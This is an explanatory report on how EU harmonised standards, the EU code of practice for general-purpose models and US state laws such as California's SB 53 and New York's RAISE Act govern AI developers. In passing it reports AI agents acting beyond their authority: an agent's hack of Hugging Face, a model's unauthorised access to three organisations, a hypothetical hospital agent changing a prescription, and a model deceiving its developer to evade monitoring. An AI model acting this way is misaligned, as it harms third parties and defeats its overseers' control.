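Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act requires the software's training data to be "sufficiently representative", but doesn't specify how many older women the data should include. A harmonised standard could set out how to measure whether the data is representative. If an authority then suspected the software of being unfair to older women, a company that had used its own method would have to persuade the authority that the method was good enough. If the company had followed the standard, the authority would have to show that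 the data didn't meet the Act's requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as moving the burden of proof to public authorities.

The company could not use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. The Commission considers the goals and definitions of that standard a poor match for the quality management system the Act requires, and has asked for a new standard.

If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write the detail itself, in documents called common specifications. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, it can do so only if it has asked for a standard and either no standards body accepted the request, or the standard was late, dealt poorly with fundamental rights, or did not match the request. There must also be no suitable standard in the *Official Journal* and none likely to appear there within a reasonable period. The Commission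 then consults an advisory forum and puts the draft to a committee of member states. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, and the Commission must repeal them once it publishes the reference of a standard that covers the same requirements.

A company may depart from a harmonised standard or a common specification, but it has more to prove if it departs from a common specification. Article 40 sets no special test for departing from a harmonised standard, so the company only has to show that its system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 41, a company that departs from a common specification must "duly justify" that its own solution is at least equivalent. The maker of the hiring software would have to compare its method with the Commission's and explain why the results are no worse.

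### Why companies follow standards they may ignore

A company that tries to comply with the law without following a standard has to build its own legal and technical argument, and it can't be sure that the authorities will accept it. It may not find out until it has sold the product across Europe. Following a standard costs far less, since other people have already worked out what is enough to comply.

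The choice can also determine who checks the product. Suppose a company makes a ride-on toy car with AI that brakes before it hits anything. Toy law lets manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards on all the relevant safety requirements. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, this company would keep that option only if it also followed harmonised standards, or common specifications, covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Otherwise it would have to pay a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a government, to check the car, and wait for the result. Makers of facial recognition systems face a similar choice. The maker of the hiring software may assess its own product either way, so the standard matters to it mainly if an authority challenges the product.

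### How late standards delayed the law

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write AI standards by April 2025, covering ten areas including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cyber security. The experts found it hard to agree even on which standards to write and what each should cover. The first public consultation on a draft, covering quality management, began on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. In spring 2026 the Commission still expected the first standards to be published later that year, and it can only start its own review after that.

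The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies would have had to meet requirements for which no harmonised standard existed, so the EU changed the dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason. Another was that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reported that only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about their official contact point by March 2026.

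The rules will now apply to systems for sensitive uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Many of the technical standards were still in development in July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

The delay will have effects well beyond 2027, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt from most of them until its maker changes the design significantly. A company could start selling its hiring software in November 2027 and go on selling the same design for years. If the customer is a public authority, the supplier has until August 2030 to comply.

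The Commission originally wanted to tie the start of the rules to the availability of standards, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates. That link would have spared companies from complying without standards. It would also have given the experts on the standards committees, many of whom work for companies that the Act regulates, some influence over when the law took effect. Companies now have to comply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, unless the EU postpones the rules again.

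The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws at the same time. A maker of medical devices could then follow one set of standards instead of two, but CEN and CENELEC will have more to write.

### Are private bodies making law?

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has twice ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards. In the first case, a builder, James Elliott Construction, had bought crushed stone from Irish Asphalt to lay under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and walls cracked. The contract required stone that met an Irish standard, which was the national version of a harmonised European one. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a harmonised standard, given that a private body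 had written it.

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such a standard forms "part of EU law". The Commission had requested the standard, the law's essential requirements limited what it could contain, and it gained legal effects when the Commission published a reference to it. But the court also held that the presumption in favour of products that meet the standard did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the stone was fit for sale under ordinary contract law. On the same reasoning, a supplier that follows every harmonised AI standard could still lose a case against a hospital if their contract promised more than the standards require.

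The second ruling was about access to standards. Standards bodies earn part of their income by selling copies of them, so people often have to pay to read a document that affects their rights. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel from products that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.

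In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the court overturned the refusal. It reasoned that people must be able to find out what the law is, and that anyone who wants to challenge a presumption of conformity needs to read the standard behind it. A rejected job applicant would be in that position if the software company relied on a standard about training data. The court left the standards' copyright in place, so the ruling helps people who ask the Commission for a copy but doesn't oblige CEN to put its whole catalogue online. In late 2024, ISO and IEC went to the EU's lower court to challenge the release of standards that contain their material.

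Both rulings strengthen the old objection that private bodies are in effect making law. CEN and CENELEC are unelected associations of national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half of the members of CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee came from companies and consultancies, and fewer than one in ten from civil society. If most companies have little practical choice but to follow a standard, the people who write it have nearly as much influence as legislators. The Court of Justice ruled in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958) that European institutions may not hand wide discretionary powers to private bodies.

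Defenders reply that public authorities control the start and end of the process. The Commission decides what to ask for, sends observers to the committee's meetings and can refuse to publish a reference to the standard. Member states and the Parliament can object to a standard, judges can interpret it, and a company can always show that it complies with the law in another way. Officials would also struggle to write detailed tests for every product, and were very slow when they tried before 1985.

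The reply is convincing for questions such as how to keep a log or protect a model's weights, where a poor answer is mostly an engineering mistake that other engineers can correct. It is weaker for questions such as how much more often hiring software may wrongly reject women than men, because that is a political choice, like deciding how much risk society should accept. The Commission could make such choices itself, and the Act lets it step in when standards deal poorly with fundamental rights. But it must first notice them while reviewing many technical documents, and it will be under pressure to approve standards that are already late.

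### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The standards in preparation concern high-risk systems. Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but none exists, so the developers of those models can't yet gain a presumption of conformity. They have an EU code of practice instead, which independent experts drafted in nine months with comments from companies and campaigners. The Commission published it in July 2025 and judged it adequate the following month.

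Three articles of the Act give the code its legal basis. Article 56 covers how codes are drawn up and lets the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, invite every developer of these models to join. Article 53 lists the duties of all these developers, such as documenting their models and having a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Until a harmonised standard is published, a developer may rely on the code to show that it meets these duties. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the Commission's *Article 53* page, and Article 55 contains the same rule.

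The code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers, and the safety and security chapter is for those with systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the work on the safety chapter said they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

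A company that signs the safety chapter commits to writing a frontier AI framework and giving the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before each release it must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and add safeguards if they are not. It then reports all this to the AI Office. It must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that none of its models has reached, but it chooses the levels itself. The chapter is more exact about serious incidents, for example giving a company two days to report one that disrupts critical infrastructure.

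Measure 3.5, on what companies do after a release, is one of the more demanding. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out its terms. A signatory has to:

- give enough independent evaluators free access to its most advanced models, including versions with very few safeguards
- publish the criteria by which it chooses evaluators
- use their findings only to assess systemic risk, and not train its models on their work without consent
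- refrain from suing or blocking evaluators who test in good faith, as long as they handle sensitive data responsibly and don't endanger the public
- normally let them publish within 30 business days

A company does not have to provide access if an equally safe model is already available to evaluators. The ban on retaliation is valuable because a developer could otherwise accuse a critical researcher of breaking its terms of use. The measure's weakness is that it does not say how many evaluators are "enough", so a company could admit two and argue that this was sufficient.

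### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

A developer that refuses to sign the EU code, as Meta did, still has the duties in Article 53 of the AI Act and, for its most advanced models, Article 55. It gives up only one way of showing that it meets those duties. The White House Accord, by contrast, places no obligations on companies that declined to sign it.

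Signing the code still has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard. The Act originally let the Commission formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. Legislators removed that power in the Omnibus, explaining that codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

| | Harmonised standard | Code of practice | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
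| Can developers of general-purpose models use it now? | No, none exists | Yes | Yes |
| What does the company show? | That it followed the standard | That it carried out the code's measures | What it did instead, and why that is adequate |
| What if the Commission has doubts? | The Commission has to show that the company fell short of the Act | The code counts as evidence, but the Commission has no presumption to disprove | The company has to persuade the Commission |

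Suppose the AI Office asks two developers of similar models, only one of which has signed the Code of Practice, for evidence that they kept looking for dangers after release. The signatory sends the names of five outside evaluators, its published criteria for choosing them and records showing that they could test a version with few safeguards. The AI Office can compare this evidence with Measure 3.5 point by point. It might object that five evaluators are too few, but both sides know which questions to discuss.

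The other developer never signed the code. It gives outsiders no access to its models, but has 40 employees who attack them and pays users who report faults. This may be lawful, because Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks but doesn't mention outside evaluators. The developer has to explain its method, show what the team found and argue that its employees would notice and report what an outsider would. The Commission has suggested that companies that haven't signed compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It has also warned that they may receive more requests for information, since it knows less about how they work.

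If a developer that signed the code and one that did not both missed the same serious danger, the Commission could find that either had broken the Act. Signing would not by itself clear the signatory, although the Commission has to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A signatory that stopped giving evaluators access would not be fined for breaking the code, because the fines are for breaking the Act. It would have to justify its new approach in the same way as the company that never signed.

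### What the Commission can do, and has done

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to fix problems. In a serious case it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). That would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 30% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €50 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

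*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, warns that a company may face enforcement just for failing to answer a request, giving inaccurate information or refusing access to a model.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office more powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can inspect the company's premises in the EU and charge it for every day it refuses to cooperate. If the company promises during an investigation to change something, the AI Office can make the promise binding and fine the company for breaking it.

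The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It expected developers to have signed the code or to comply with the code's three chapters in another way, and it asked more questions of those with systemic-risk models. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The Commission did not name them. It left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

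The Commission's tone hardened in September as reports of rogue agents accumulated. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

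In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about two incidents from the summer: an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

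Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing on a model that is not yet on the market, and both companies were testing during the incidents. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's *development* as well as its use, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission probably has a better case if the company later released the model in Europe. If the company never releases it there, the EU may have little power over what the model does in a laboratory in California, even if the model breaks into a European company's computers.

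The Commission may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the Commission's model evaluation unit at 36 people. The experts behind the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 for enforcing the whole Act. A team of 36 can read the answers to a round of questions, but would struggle to test models from a dozen developers that each release several a year.

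### The developers' case for leading

In September 2026, while the Commission was waiting for answers, leading developers argued that industry should play a larger part in setting safety rules. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted to deal with the risks of AI hacking through fast-changing industry practices developed alongside government oversight. The companies argued that this approach could prevent a "race to the bottom", in which each company cuts safeguards to keep up with the others. They also wanted more coordination on the pace of development.

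The EU's experience supports the argument that formal standards are slow. More than three years after the Commission first requested standards for the high-risk rules, they were still not ready. A shared industry practice could also help limit a race to the bottom, since a company gives up less by adding a safeguard if its competitors add it too.

Independent experts led the drafting of the code of practice and it was ready in nine months, so rules can be written quickly without developers being in charge. EU law also already gives developers room to lead. The code requires "state-of-the-art" frameworks, so its requirements rise as industry practice improves. Its signatories agreed that a more efficient method deserves recognition if a developer can show it is at least as safe, and a company that dislikes the code can propose its own means of compliance. In each case the developer has to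 convince the Commission, which can do its job only if companies tell it what has happened. Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

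## What do US statutes require companies to do about standards?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so the binding rules on frontier AI come from the states. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, but lets them decide how much to commit to.

### What California asks for

The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A hospital that buys an agent from one of these companies is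 neither, so it has no obligations under the Act.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics. These topics include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what the company does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

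The first topic the framework must cover is how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Act doesn't name any standard or require a company to adopt one. A company could probably comply by writing that it reviews the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 every year and uses the parts it finds helpful. But if it writes that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, that voluntary standard becomes binding on it, because California can penalise a company for failing to do what its framework says.

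California's legislators explained that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 turned this custom into a legal duty by requiring the large developers it covers to publish a framework. Some companies had promised one at the Seoul summit but had not published it.

The Act also requires a public report with each new frontier model. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its framework, but the ban doesn't cover statements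 that were reasonable and made in good faith.

An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030 and set a revenue threshold of $100 million. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators dropped the audit requirement and raised the threshold to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm.

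### One skipped test, two outcomes

Suppose a large developer's framework says that, before each new model is released, an outside laboratory will test whether it could help with biological weapons. The company falls behind schedule, skips the test and releases a model. It has failed to comply with its own framework, so the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Claiming in its public report that it had followed the framework would probably be a second violation.

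A competitor states in its framework only that it uses outside laboratories "where appropriate", and it releases an equally capable model that no outsider has tested. The attorney general would have to argue that a test was appropriate, and would probably lose because the policy leaves that decision to the company. The competitor has not violated SB 53, even if its model is the more dangerous of the two.

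The Act therefore gives lawyers a reason to take firm promises out of frameworks. A company can also remove a promise later. It has 30 days after making a material change to its framework to publish the new version with a justification, so it might release a model before the public learns that it has dropped a test.

Companies can also put some commitments in a document other than the framework SB 53 requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. The attorney general might still argue that the policy counts as a framework, because the Act defines the term broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. If that argument failed, a company could put its most ambitious commitments in a voluntary policy that the state couldn't enforce.

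The competitor must still disclose in its report on the new model how far outside evaluators were involved, so customers and journalists could see that none were and ask why. The Act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities, and large developers must give them a way to raise concerns anonymously. These protections matter for the first developer too, because few people outside the company would otherwise know about the skipped test.

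A company can comply fully with California's SB 53 by faithfully following a weak framework, because the law sets no minimum level of safety, such as a test result that a model must achieve. The legislators' caution is understandable, since setting a minimum would have required them to choose a test when no standards body had agreed on one, and to keep it up to date.

### Incidents and penalties

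A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These deadlines apply to few incidents. An incident counts if:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
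- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The visa applications from Anthropic's model hurt nobody, and the false murder tip in Philadelphia is not known to have hurt anyone, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report either incident under California's SB 53. The Super Intelligence Force's demand covers far more incidents than SB 53, but no statute requires companies to comply with it.

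SB 53 could, however, give legal force to federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, rule or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated document instead, and it breaks California law if it fails to do so.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case. They apply only to large developers, so a startup with little revenue that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under the Act if it doesn't. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, while the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act would be 3%. The bad publicity from losing a case would probably cost such a company more than the fine.

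### What New York adds

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have set a vague minimum level of safety by banning developers from releasing any frontier model whose release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban and copied most of California's law.

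The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definitions and thresholds and also requires companies to follow their own frameworks. It differs mainly in these ways.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the company "handles" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
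| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
| Power to add requirements | Limited | A new state office can write rules, including further reporting duties |

New York could argue that the competitor's statement that it uses outside laboratories "where appropriate" isn't a description "in detail", and that the company has therefore failed to publish a compliant framework. The state still couldn't require the company to have a test done.

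New York bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current registration statement. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the Act doesn't let the office reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any other penalty.

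The new office, in the state's Department of Financial Services, may matter more than the larger fines. If many frameworks turn out to be vague, the office can demand more information without waiting for the legislature. Its power to write rules covers reporting and publication, so it would have a weaker legal basis for setting a maximum level of risk.

### Rewarding companies that follow a standard

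A legislature can also encourage companies to follow a standard by protecting those that do. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects companies that follow the NIST profile for generative AI, but the protection is narrower than it first appears.

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the chapter with the main rules, bans several kinds of deliberate misconduct. For example, a company may not design an AI system to encourage people to commit crimes, or use one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one it couldn't, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

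A company escapes liability if it discovers the violation itself through feedback, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. An internal review protects the company only if the company also "substantially complies" with the NIST profile or another recognised risk management framework, a condition that doesn't apply to the other three routes.

Suppose a rogue team at a software company designs a chatbot to steer users towards illegal gambling. If the company's internal review uncovers this, the review protects it from liability only if it has substantially followed the NIST profile. If its testers find the problem instead, the company is not liable even if it has ignored the profile.

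Lawyers read this provision differently. Greenberg Traurig lists compliance with NIST's framework as a complete protection, so the gambling company would be protected even if a journalist had exposed the chatbot. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats compliance as a condition of relying on an internal review. The wording supports the second reading, because the NIST clause is one item in a list of ways to discover a violation. Until a court decides, a company that relies on Greenberg Traurig's broader reading is taking a risk. It also can't be sure what "substantially complies" means for a profile with more than 200 optional suggestions.

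The Colorado General Assembly (2024) planned a similar defence in a law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. To use it, a company had to discover and fix the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. Apart from that violation, it also had to comply with both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with an equivalent framework, or with one that the attorney general had designated. The defence would have worked only against the attorney general, so it would not have helped a company sued by a rejected job applicant under discrimination law.

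No company ever used it. xAI challenged the law in court, and a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The state's attorney general had also confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026). Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, about six weeks before the original was due to take effect.

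The replacement starts on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's case delays it. It drops both the defence and the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. Under the Colorado General Assembly's final text, companies must instead tell people when AI materially influences such a decision, explain a bad outcome within 30 days and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that losing the defence matters less than it seems, because the new duties are clearer. This is a fair point, since a company can easily tell whether it sent a notice but could never be certain that it had taken reasonable care. Even so, companies in Colorado have lost a legal reason to follow the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

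### Who has to prove what

A safe harbour puts much less pressure on a company than a mandate does. A company breaks the law as soon as it departs from a mandatory standard, but it can ignore a standard that only offers a safe harbour for years without consequence, so long as nothing else goes wrong.

| | Mandate | Safe harbour | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | SB 53's duty to follow one's own framework | Colorado's 2024 defence | The EU's harmonised standards |
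| Is it unlawful to ignore the standard? | Yes | No | No |
| Who has to prove what? | The state proves that the company departed from it | The company proves that it followed it and met the other conditions | If the company followed it, the authority has to prove that the product still falls short |

Colorado's law explicitly puts the burden of proof on the company. The Texas law is less clear. It presumes that a company used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", so the state would normally have to prove otherwise, but none of the chapter's prohibitions mentions reasonable care. The law also doesn't specify who must prove that a company discovered its own violation. A defendant who relies on an exception usually has to prove that it applies, so a Texas company would be wise to keep records of its reviews and of how it follows the NIST profile.

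The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Under a safe harbour like Colorado's, the burden is on the company, so a company that claims it ran an internal review but has lost the report will lose. SB 53 puts the burden on the state, which loses if it suspects that a company skipped a test but can't find out whether it did.

A safe harbour also gives companies more reason to follow a standard when it protects them from liability they are likely to face. Colorado's original law exposed any company that failed to take reasonable care to liability, so many would have wanted the defence. Texas mostly punishes intentional wrongdoing, which few companies expect to commit, so its protection gives them little reason to spend money on following the NIST profile.

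### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. The clearest public dispute arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for hacking ability. The group argued that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by any model with that rating. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

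The dispute was about what OpenAI meant by its own sentence, not whether the model was safe. The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, so a court could settle the meaning only if the attorney general brought a case, and OpenAI could rewrite the sentence in the meantime.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report should give the first official indication of how often developers use the reporting system.

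Florida is trying a different route to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Such a ban would restrict OpenAI far more than any fine under SB 53, but it would not bind other companies.

### Can Washington override these laws?

Congress can override state AI laws because federal statutes prevail over state ones. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. While the bill was pending, the governor of Texas signed his state's AI law. He said in his signing message that he did so because nobody yet knew what federal law would require. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on enforcement from the bill.

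President Trump tried again with an executive order on 11 December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes his call for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of "50 discordant State ones". The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with this policy, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

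An executive order can't repeal a state law. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and there is no federal statute on frontier AI. The department could argue that SB 53 regulates business beyond the state's borders, or that forcing companies to publish their views on risk violates the First Amendment. Until a court agrees, developers have to comply.

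### The bills in Congress

Several federal bills would impose stronger duties than any state does. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, which neither California nor New York can do. The draft would also override state AI laws. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

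Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were also pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A bill they introduced in 2025 would require developers to test advanced models through a Department of Energy programme before deploying them. Developers that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, whereas the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

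At the end of September, supporters of two AI safety bills tried to fast-track them through the Senate, which works only if no senator objects. Lau and colleagues report that Republicans objected to both. One of the bills was Senator Mark Warner's, and *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) describes his promise to keep trying. An objection doesn't defeat a bill, but the sponsor must then get Senate leaders to schedule time for a debate and a vote.

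The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. None had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trump, who can veto any bill Congress passes, remained opposed to regulation, according to *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026). Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

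### One standard or fifty?

One argument for a single national standard is that developers don't train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state effectively sets the rules for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. Complying with different rules also costs money without necessarily making anyone safer. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites the two reporting deadlines, 15 days and 72 hours, as an example of a regulatory patchwork. Colorado's experience also supports the argument, because many companies probably set up risk management programmes for a law that the state repealed before it took effect.

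The federal government is also better placed to judge some of the risks. It has the classified information on biological weapons and foreign hackers that a state office lacks, and it can negotiate with other countries.

Supporters of state laws reply that states acted while Congress did not. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and New York then copied most of it. For frontier developers, the differences between state laws are so far quite small. A company that reports every critical incident within 72 hours meets both states' deadlines, and it can publish one framework for both. Compliance would cost more if twenty states each required their own registration and fee. States can also try different rules, and if New York's office finds that its "in detail" wording produces better frameworks, Congress can adopt it.

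California and New York have also prepared for a federal standard. Both would accept reports made under federal rules at least as strict as their own. Neither state does this for the framework itself, though Congress could add a similar provision.

The argument for uniformity is strongest when a federal bill contains real duties. The Senate draft would have replaced state laws with a duty of care and a power to block releases, and someone who cares mainly about safety could reasonably accept that exchange. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their laws without replacing them with a federal safety standard. Developers across the country could then have written whatever they liked in their frameworks and ignored it.

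## Can a company be held liable in court for falling below industry standards?

A developer complies with SB 53 if it writes a weak framework and follows it, but it can still lose a lawsuit. If its model injures someone, that person can sue for negligence, which in the United States is mostly judge-made law. Industry standards are part of the evidence on whether the company took reasonable care.

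### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose an AI agent in a hospital changes a patient's prescription without permission, and the overdose damages her kidneys. To win a negligence case against the developer, she has to prove four things:

1. **Duty.** The developer owed her a duty to take reasonable care. Companies usually owe this to anyone whom their conduct could foreseeably injure.
2. **Breach.** It took less care than a reasonable company would have taken in the circumstances.
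3. **Causation.** She would have escaped the injury if the developer had been careful, and the injury is the kind of harm that made its conduct careless.
4. **Damage.** She suffered a loss that the law compensates, such as a physical injury.

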